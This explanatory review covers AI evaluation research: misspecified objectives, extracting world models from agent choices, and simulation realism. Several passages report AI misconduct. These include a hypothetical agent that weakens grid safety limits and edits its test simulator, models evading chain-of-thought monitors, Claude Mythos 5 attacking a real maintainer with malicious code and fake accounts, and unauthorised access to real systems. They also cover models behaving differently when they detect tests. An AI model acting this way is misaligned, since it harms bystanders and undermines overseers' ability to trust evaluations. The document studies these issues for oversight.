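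The floor of zero limits the loss here. By the paper's main theorem, if an omitted quantity can fall far enough, fully optimising the score will push the true value below any chosen level. This holds only if, for every such level, the possible states with at least that much true value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can meet this condition, but it fails if, say, extra revenue can always make up for lost well-being.

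The delivery robot's score leaves out the pupils at the crossing. While the robot can only choose between the bridge and the road, it can add at most 20 minutes to their combined waiting time on a school day. If the operator also let it control the crossing signal, it would keep 40 pupils waiting for ten minutes each, 400 minutes in all, to save one second on a delivery. The evaluator leaves out the same thing in both cases, but the robot has more ways to exploit the omission when it controls the signal. Leaving out the van's colour is still harmless, since nobody cares about it and the robot gains nothing by changing it.

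Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, one of which is to forbid the agent from changing anything the score omits. Every gain in the score is then a real gain, but someone must know what the score omits, and the rule can also block good changes. In the example it would block every good change, because the system starts with no resources to spare.

The other remedy is to revise the score as the agent works, so that it always covers the quantities where extra resources do the most good. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four quantities reach 5, when the operator should stop the agent. The paper proves that this approach makes the outcome better at each step if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. So the operator can use an incomplete score, but has to keep watching the quantities the score leaves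 out.

### How much must a designer specify in advance?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens if nobody revises an objective that depends only on outcomes. Their baseline is the best uninformed policy, meaning the best policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between that policy's value and the much lower value of optimising an arbitrary objective. Incompetence is fairly safe by this definition, because a robot that moves at random, for example, just falls over.

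In one example, an AI agent maintains the software of a power grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

The main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. If the agent is capable enough to find the best policy for whatever objective it has, the number of bits is at least

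(1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

Here v is the safety threshold. The number b is slightly more than the average value an agent achieves by optimising an objective unrelated to what people want. The number p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the most achievable outcome when it tries to, averaged over the environments it might face.

With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. That is not much, so the theorem is alarming only if its inputs are far more extreme, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the agent cannot achieve some of them. But terabytes would be necessary only if acceptable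 outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, because anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are too. A second version lets similar outcomes share the same value, and the paper argues that the requirement stays very large. But this version still assumes that the value of one group of outcomes reveals nothing about the value of any other group. How much information a real objective needs depends heavily on how well an agent can generalise from what people tell it, which the paper mostly leaves to future work.

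Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent given an objective with very little information can still do better than the best uninformed policy, provided it does not optimise that objective too hard. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping an agent close to its earlier behaviour or by stopping its training early. The proof does not establish how much optimisation is right. In the recommendation example, the true value peaks at a score of 10 and then falls while the score keeps rising to 14.14, so a developer could not tell from the score when to stop.

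## Can an evaluator recover the environment model from the agent itself?

An evaluator with a poor model of the environment may be judging an agent that has a good one. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They also show that an evaluator can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The method would therefore work even if a company kept the agent's internals secret.

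### What the theorem assumes

The environment is an MDP without a reward. It has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals such as "reach the depot, then take the bridge route, then find the bridge open". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

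For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best policy reaches 80% of the time. The agent must also be deterministic, but it doesn't matter how developers built or trained it.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the delivery robot knows how often the bridge is open and the evaluator does not. The evaluator gives the robot a goal that involves ten trips to the bridge. If the robot loads a red crate first, it succeeds when the bridge is open on at most k of the trips, and if it loads a blue crate first, it succeeds when the bridge is open on more than k. The crates don't affect the bridge and only show which alternative the robot has picked. The evaluator then repeats the test with other values of k.

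If p is really 0.9, a robot that always picks the likelier alternative chooses as follows.

| k | Open on at most k trips | Open on more than k trips | Crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | blue |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | blue |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | red |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | red |

The robot switches to red at k = 9, so the evaluator estimates p at 9/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any p between about 0.84 and 0.93. That whole range is above 0.8, so the estimate is precise enough to rank the bridge above the road but not to score the choice. The evaluator only needs to see which crate the robot loads, so the robot doesn't have to make any trips.

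The evaluator can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state. A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the first choice and two for each attempt. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. A goal of that depth contains 25 attempts, and an evaluator who watched 25 real attempts and counted the results would typically be off by about 0.1 too.

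The evaluator's estimate is less precise when the agent is less competent. With δ = 0.5, the robot could still load the blue crate at k = 9, because 35% is more than half of 65%. It would then switch at k = 10, and the evaluator would conclude that the bridge never closes. But the error shrinks as goals get deeper, even for agents that often fail. With δ = 0.9, a depth of 501 gives the same bound of 0.1 as a depth of 51 for an agent that never fails.

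The agent's choices, like records of past trips, are a poor guide to rare events, including disasters. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance per trip, the safer bet over 25 trips is that it will not happen at all, so the evaluator estimates its probability at zero. The same is true of any event with a chance below about 2.7% per trip. To tell 1 in 1,000 from zero, the evaluator would need goals with at least 693 attempts.

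### Short-sighted agents reveal nothing

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action picks whichever action is most likely to achieve the goal at once. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that an evaluator cannot put limits on any individual probability from the choices of a short-sighted agent, even a perfect one. The evaluator may learn that one action is at least as likely to work as another, but not how likely either is.

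Longer goals reveal more because they let the evaluator test the same event over repeated trials. A robot choosing between "at most nine of ten" and "more than nine of ten" has to compare p with a known threshold, while a robot choosing between two routes for a single trip compares p with another unknown.

### How well extraction worked in a small world

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents built a model of the environment from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, then used that model to plan. The extraction program had access only to the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

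Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The extraction still worked because the agents did well enough on average. Deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the best-trained agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in the agents' own models, which no question about their choices could correct.

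All these agents started with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the extraction program can recover an existing model, but not that an agent trained without one would acquire it. The evidence for that claim is the proof.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 0.5. The method needs this limit because an agent could choose its crate by flipping a coin. Exactly one of the two alternatives will come true, so this agent would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, even though its choices are unrelated to p. Even below the limit, the guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's. For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

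Cifuentes also proves that the evaluator can use much simpler goals. Suppose the robot must find the bridge either open on r trips in a row or closed on a single trip. With p = 0.9, the chance of 21 open trips in a row is 10.9%, which is better than the 10% chance of a closure, but the chance of 22 is only 9.8%. A perfect robot therefore switches from pursuing the open trips to pursuing the closure when r rises from 21 to 22, so the evaluator can infer that p is between 0.897 and 0.901.

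The theorem also extends to partial observability, and it holds even if the agent can't see anything. Because the goals have no deadline, a blind robot that wanders at random will eventually make as many trips as the goal requires. Its only real decision is which crate to load, and it has to know p to decide well.

This result depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens, so that the robot can succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to the robot's observations instead, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for being slow. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent with a limited view must know about everything it cannot see.

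### How much one policy reveals

The theorem requires an agent that will pursue whatever goal the evaluator sets. Many agents do only one job, and an evaluator learns far less about the environment from watching them. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much can be learned from such an agent in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*.

Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with n states and m actions. The evaluator initially knows nothing about it, so every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues show, by swapping the labels of actions, that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information.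 This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state.

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the optimal policy gives the evaluator 20 bits of information, or about one eighteenth of a bit for each of the 360 free transition probabilities. With a single reward, then, the evaluator can't recover anything like a full model. Harwood and colleagues also consider the goals in the original theorem unnatural, and rewards are closer than those goals to how developers train agents.

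### Certifying one transition at a time

Competence at every goal is a demanding requirement because small failures compound. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to reach a goal once is less than half as likely as the best policy to reach it 69 times in a row. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly, and that an evaluator should check individual transitions.

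For each transition, they use goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. The robot might have to choose between finding the bridge open on exactly nine of ten trips and on exactly ten. For N attempts and δ below 0.5, the error is at most

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × [1/(2(N + 1)) + δP(1 − P)].

With P = 0.5 and 25 attempts (a depth of 51), this bound is about 0.019 with no failures and 0.055 with δ = 0.1. The original theorem gives 0.1 and 0.105 for the same cases. N counts attempts in Lu and colleagues' proof, but they state their bound as if N were the goal's depth. Entering 51 for N gives 0.0096 and 0.043, which are the values for 51 attempts and therefore a depth of 103.

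The certification program takes the true probability of a transition as an input. It computes a range from the agent's choices and issues a certificate only if the true probability lies within that range. Lu and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that a simulator, past records or a targeted measurement can often supply the probability of one transition. They add that only the certificate requires the true probability, since the estimate comes from the agent's choices.

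An evaluator who already has the true probability learns nothing about the environment this way, but can use the certificate to find out where the agent's knowledge is good enough to rely on. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

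Strict certificates are rare. Among transitions sampled from a 20-state world, 46% passed with δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, but only 3.2% passed with δ = 0.01 and 400 attempts.

### What an evaluator gains

The extraction theorem assumes that the agent is competent, which is often what the evaluator is trying to find out. Suppose the robot takes the road every morning. An evaluator who assumes that it decides well will infer that p is below 0.8, because only then is the road the better route. The robot's choice is correct in the inferred model, but it actually wastes 5 minutes a trip. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a wrong model in which the same behaviour meets the standard.

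Testing the agent's competence first is hard because δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, and the evaluator doesn't know how well that policy would do. For the either-or goals, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on δ. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that succeeds at least half the time has a δ of at most 0.5. But to measure the success rate, the evaluator would have to watch the robot make the ten trips repeatedly, and could count how often the bridge was open during those trips instead.

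Extraction is therefore most useful when there is independent evidence that the agent is competent, and when learning about the environment without questioning the agent would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Richens and colleagues hope it will help people oversee agents that know more than their overseers, since the extracted model improves as the agent does. It doesn't solve informed oversight, though, because an agent that knows why the evaluator is asking could make choices that misrepresent its model of the environment. The theorem excludes such an agent by assumption, since it would be failing at goals it could have reached.

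The evaluator must also supply the list of states. If the list omits the pupils at the crossing, the evaluator won't learn about them by asking about the listed states, even if the robot can predict exactly when they will be there. But a complete list can be unmanageably long. The maze with 625 cells and 5 actions has almost two million combinations of state, action and next state, although most of them are impossible moves.

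The evaluator recovers the environment's dynamics, meaning what is likely to follow from each action. It can't learn from these probabilities what the agent will aim for when nobody sets it a goal, or whether an outcome is good, so it has to bring its own standard. Unlike a value-equivalent model, an accurate set of transition probabilities lets the evaluator judge any policy by any standard that depends on the listed states and actions.

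### Two models behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, are more pessimistic about what behaviour reveals. They assume the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the evaluator has observed it, and ask whether the evaluator can tell what the agent will prefer when conditions change.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, and 40% are at level 1. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone at level 1. The researchers construct two internal models that agree on everything the evaluator has observed. The share of patients who recover is as follows.

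| | Without the second drug, both models | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B. The two models make the same predictions for patients who are naturally at level 1. They differ on what would happen to the other 60% if a drug moved them to level 1, which the evaluator has never seen happen.

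The evaluator can rule out a choice if the new condition was common enough before the change. Among patients naturally at level 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. If more than two thirds of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the untested patients would have been too few to reverse the comparison, and the evaluator would know that the AI will not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition and prove that observing the agent in more environments can narrow the possibilities further.

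If the agent learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, the evaluator can't rule out any choice, however much data it has. The same is true if the agent pursues a goal with no known connection to the one the evaluator measures. Behaviour also can't show whether an agent regards its decisions as fair, if fairness means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with an agent that sees no unfairness.

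### Do the results conflict?

Richens, Bellot and Everitt co-wrote both papers, and the results are compatible because the extraction theorem concerns new goals in the same environment, while the limits on prediction concern a changed environment. In the medical example, the evaluator already has the probabilities that extraction would provide. Both internal models agree on those probabilities, so even perfect extraction would not show which model the AI has.

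Richens and colleagues explain why coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two features of a state change together, such as blood pressure and a disease. To plan in the existing environment, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination is after each action, not which feature affects the other. But once a drug changes blood pressure directly, the agent needs to know the direction of the effect to predict whether the disease will change too.

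The extraction method can also recover an agent's own model, even if that model is wrong, provided the evaluator assumes that the agent acts competently given that model. The method still recovers only the probabilities of outcomes for the actions the evaluator asks about. To tell model A from model B, the evaluator would have to include "give the second drug" among those actions and set goals that involve it. The AI's choices would then show what it expects the drug to do, but not whether it is right, since it has never had the chance to learn the drug's effects.

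## How realistic must a test environment be?

An evaluator who cannot predict how an agent will behave in a new situation can simulate the situation and observe the agent. The delivery robot's operator might run its software in a simulated town for a thousand mornings before letting the robot onto a street. No simulation can include everything in a real town, so the operator has to decide what to include.

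Rosas and colleagues base their answer on a thought experiment from philosophy. Someone keeps a brain alive in a vat and connects it to a computer, which reads the brain's outgoing signals and returns the signals a body would have sent. If the computer does this well enough, the brain may be unable to tell it is in a vat. An AI agent is in a similar position, because it knows the world only through what it receives in response to its actions.

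### The interface

Rosas and colleagues call this relationship between actions and what comes back the agent's interface. For every sequence of actions a, it gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes y that could reach the agent:

p(y₀, y₁, …, y_t | a₀, a₁, …, a_t).

An outcome is what the agent observes at a given step, plus any reward it receives. It can depend on present and past actions but not future ones.

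Two environments with the same interface look identical to every agent. The probability of any complete record of actions and outcomes is the product of how likely the agent was to choose each action, given what it had received so far, and how likely each outcome was to follow. Since the choices depend only on the agent and the outcomes only on the interface, every record is equally likely in both environments. Even the most intelligent agent can therefore only guess which one it is in. It also behaves the same way in both, so a test environment with the same interface as the real one shows what the agent would really do.

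A test environment can differ from the real one in every way except the interface it presents to the agent. For example, if a robot receives only a one-word report on a bridge each morning, a program that randomly reports "open" 90% of the time can replace the river, the ships and the bridge, provided that closures on different days are independent. Rosas and colleagues recommend that designers consider all the models that produce the right interface and choose among them based on the test's purpose.

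### Six kinds of morning

Suppose the robot has time to check only one route before it leaves, so it learns either whether the bridge is open or whether the road is clear. In the operator's simulation, the bridge can be open, closed by a ship or closed by ice, and the road can be clear or jammed, which makes six states. Each morning's state is independent of the previous morning's.

The operator can first use the bisimulation rule to merge equivalent states. Ships and ice lead to the same reports, so four states remain: both routes usable, only the bridge, only the road, and neither. No two of these are equivalent, because each pair would differ on some check.

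A much smaller simulation can have the same interface. The robot never checks both routes on the same morning, and nothing it has seen before helps it predict today's report, so a program with a single state can draw each report with the right odds. Even if ice tends to close the bridge and jam the road on the same days, the program can ignore the connection. Merging cannot produce this program, because it only combines states that behave alike.

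Now suppose that each evening the robot also receives a perfectly accurate forecast of which of the four mornings is coming. The simulated reports have to match the forecast, so an ordinary simulation needs all four states. Rosas and colleagues describe how to shrink such a model by allowing negative "probabilities". The table shows how this works here.

| Kind of morning | Chance that a check finds the bridge open | Chance that a check finds the road clear |
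|---|---|---|
| Both routes usable | 100% | 100% |
| Only the bridge | 100% | 0% |
| Only the road | 0% | 100% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

The row for "neither" equals the row for "only the bridge" plus the row for "only the road" minus the row for "both routes usable". The operator can therefore delete "neither" and represent it by giving those three states weights of 1, 1 and −1. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities should, and every report still has the right probability. But the operator cannot simulate a morning by drawing a state at random with these weights, because a probability cannot be negative.

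Practical algorithms can reduce any model with negative weights to the smallest possible number of states. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary model.

### What an agent could learn

A third way to build a small simulation is to keep only the information from the past that helps predict the future. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every possible sequence of later actions. When the robot receives no forecasts, all its histories belong to one state. When it does receive them, there are four states, and the latest forecast determines which one the robot is in.

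Rosas and colleagues prove that this construction, called the ε-transducer, is the smallest model that uses only past information, and that it is unique apart from the labels on its states. Any agent that predicts as well as possible must track the same states. An evaluator can therefore use the model to work out everything an agent could learn during a test.

In one example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards but sees only the colour of the top one. It can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the bottom. They replace the 13! (about 6.2 billion) possible orders of the cards with roughly 13² = 169 states, which record how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle.

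This count is right only if the robot always shuffles before it reaches the end of the deck. Otherwise the same cards come up again, and the order of their colours matters too. Remembering that order takes up to about 16,000 states, still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion.

An ε-transducer can need more states than an ordinary simulation. For example, a bridge might tend to stay as it was the day before, and the robot's sensor might sometimes be wrong. An ordinary simulation needs two states, open and closed. But different sequences of readings leave the robot with different probabilities that the bridge is open, and the ε-transducer needs a separate state for each probability.

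### Tracing a bad outcome backwards

The smallest simulation is often the hardest to interpret. If a simulation uses negative weights, the operator can calculate the odds of any report but cannot look up what was happening in the simulated town when the robot received it. The one-state program contains no bridge or road. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose.

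When a test ends badly and the operator wants to know why, some models can run backwards from the final state, giving the probabilities of the states and outcomes that led to it. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the probability of the earlier state, given the state that followed, depends on nothing the agent did except the action taken between them.

A robot that only moves cards from top to bottom or from bottom to top meets this condition, because the order after each move could have come from only one earlier order. Shuffling violates the condition, because if the deck began in a known order, the likely order just before a shuffle depends on the robot's earlier actions.

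Even when an evaluator cannot run a model backwards, they can use later evidence to estimate earlier states. For example, if ships close the bridge on 7% of mornings and ice closes it on 3%, a ship is the cause of a closure 70% of the time. An operator who has merged the two causes cannot make this estimate. Merging them did not affect the robot's behaviour, but it removed information that would have helped explain the delay.

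### Stricter than value equivalence, but blind to bystanders

Matching the interface is a stricter requirement than value equivalence. A simulation with a permanent queue at the bridge gives the right average delivery time, but a robot with a camera would see a queue that never occurs in reality. A value-equivalent model also covers only a stated list of policies, whereas a simulation with the right interface works for any agent, including one that chooses its route by the colour of its van. This generality is useful when the evaluator doesn't know what the agent will react to.

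But the requirement can also be too weak, because the smallest simulation that meets it leaves out the pupils at the crossing, whom the robot never notices. The operator can keep them by adding their waiting time to the list of outcomes, which the simulation records but does not pass on to the robot. Any smaller version must then reproduce the waiting time too, so school days and holidays remain separate.

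The theory also assumes a perfect match, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. Over time, small errors can allow a robot to detect a simulation. If the simulated bridge is open on 80% of mornings instead of 90%, a single report is only weak evidence of a simulation or of reality. But a record of 20 closures in 100 mornings is about 85 times as likely in the simulation as in reality, so a robot that knows the real rate could be fairly sure it was in a test.

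A language model agent's interface includes every web page, file and error message it can request. Matching all of these is much harder than matching a one-word report.

### Agents that notice tests

Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to tell that it is being tested, together with any change in behaviour that follows. An agent that thinks its targets are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, in which case the test understates the risk it poses.

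Researchers usually measure test awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, or by questioning the model afterwards. Both methods rely on what the model writes, so they may miss cases where it detects a test without mentioning it.

Awareness of being tested does not increase with every new model. In tests in 2025, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But such awareness has continued to make results hard to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested whether later Claude models would undermine safety research, it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

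OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, so that reasoning is a less reliable measure of awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. Comparing two models provides too little evidence for that conclusion, but the increase is worrying.

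### When the target was a real person

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

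Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation for the attack is that it thought they were not real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident.

During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the replies to the model's commands, so nothing the model did reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model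 whether attacking the maintainer was within the scope of its task and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. This fell to 3 of 25 runs only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

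Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file is not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

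They call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the assigned task. The one-sided errors fit that explanation, but the evidence for the cause is indirect because AISI lacks information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

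The replay was itself a simulation, so a model might have correctly suspected that the added information was false and ignored it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay for this reason. The problem seems smaller for Mythos 5, which in related tests seldom stated that the replies to its commands were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. The original incident strongly supports this, because the model described real people as simulated, and an evaluator who excused every attack on a target the model called simulated would have excused that one too.

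### One hundred simulated exercises

To check whether the incident was isolated, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, and the model could try to attack a target outside its scope instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated.

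| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. The replies really were fabricated, and the model might have been more careful with a real target. But its instructions did not permit these attacks even in the simulation.

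The low rates for the newest Claude models are ambiguous for a different reason. The models may have become better behaved, or better at recognising when they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of its runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Later Claude models suspected one much more often, and they rarely or never delivered an attack.

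An unrealistically difficult simulation can also make a model look safer than it is. When Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra did not go through with an attack, it mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 could not get an email address or create an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because the model might attack more often where attacking is easier.

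Models could not reliably tell whether the environment was real. In one run, Mythos 5 examined a security certificate, decided that no simulation could have a genuine one, and concluded that it was connected to the real GitHub. In another, it concluded that GitHub was fabricated. GitHub was simulated in both runs. Every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that internet services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs contained both statements.

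### The cost of realism

The simplest way to make a test realistic is to use the real world, which has the right interface by definition. AISI partly did this by giving models real internet access. The test revealed behaviour that a closed exercise might have missed, but it did so by exposing real people to an attack. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

The replay was a compromise that started from a real run and used a simulator whose replies were based on the original records. This seems to have been convincing enough to give useful results for most models, but it was not for GPT-6 Astra. AISI is working on more realistic simulations so that it can compare models directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test based on real activity, a simulated deployment that used internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to forecast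 misbehaviour.

The 16 additions to the summary were another attempt to make the situation more convincing. They greatly changed what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer but not how often it attacked. Making a test more believable may therefore change a model's answers without changing the behaviour the test is meant to measure. This result comes from one incident, though, and a model quicker to suspect a test might react differently.

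Agents can also mistake reality for a test because someone has told them it is one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious.

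More realistic tests would make it harder for an agent to detect that it has mistaken a real target for a simulated one. If a simulation has exactly the same interface as the internet, an agent cannot tell which one it is connected to. An agent that attacks only targets it believes to be simulated would then sometimes attack real ones.

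## How well do simplified environments predict behaviour in real deployments?

Researchers can check verdicts from a simplified environment by running the same agents in the real one and comparing the results. The best data come from robotics. Developers would like to avoid real trials, which are slow and expensive and can damage the robot, but they can run enough of them to check a simulator.

Many recent simulators are video generators trained on recordings of robots. The generator receives the current camera image and the robot's next movements, and produces the frames that should follow. The robot's policy uses those frames to choose the next movements, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or an AI model that can interpret images judges whether the robot completed the task.

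### Three simulators checked against real robots

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three publicly available robot-arm policies this way, starting each simulated attempt from a photograph of a real scene. PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, an online summary of the paper, gives the detailed results, which cover 17 tasks.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

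*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a laptop. The simulator's training data included neither the laboratory nor the camera positions used in the tests.

| Simulator | Policies | Correlation with real success | Ranking of policies | Predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 3 | 0.78, over results for single tasks | right | within 4 percentage points of the real averages |
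| Veo | 8 | 0.86, for one policy under changed conditions | right | too low |
| Ctrl-World | 3 | 0.83, over 21 pairs of policy and task | right | 15 to 27 points too low on average |

A correlation of 1 means that predicted and real success lie exactly on a rising straight line. The three correlations measure different things, so they don't show which simulator is best.

### The right ranking with the wrong success rates

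Averaged over the seven tasks in Guo and colleagues' study, the three policies succeeded 34%, 48% and 76% of the time in reality, but 19%, 29% and 49% of the time in the simulator. An operator relying on the simulator results would correctly identify the best policy, but would wrongly reject it if they required a 70% success rate.

The correlation does not reveal this problem, because a simulator that always halved the true success rate would still have a correlation of 1. An evaluator could correct such a simulator by doubling its predictions, but the errors in Guo and colleagues' results are less regular. The best policy closed the laptop in 70% of real attempts and 5% of simulated ones, and stacked objects in 65% of real attempts and 55% of simulated ones. The simulator therefore makes the policy look far better at stacking objects than at closing the laptop, although it was slightly worse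 at stacking in the real attempts.

Within each task, the simulator never reversed the order of two policies, although it twice gave a tie where their real success rates differed.

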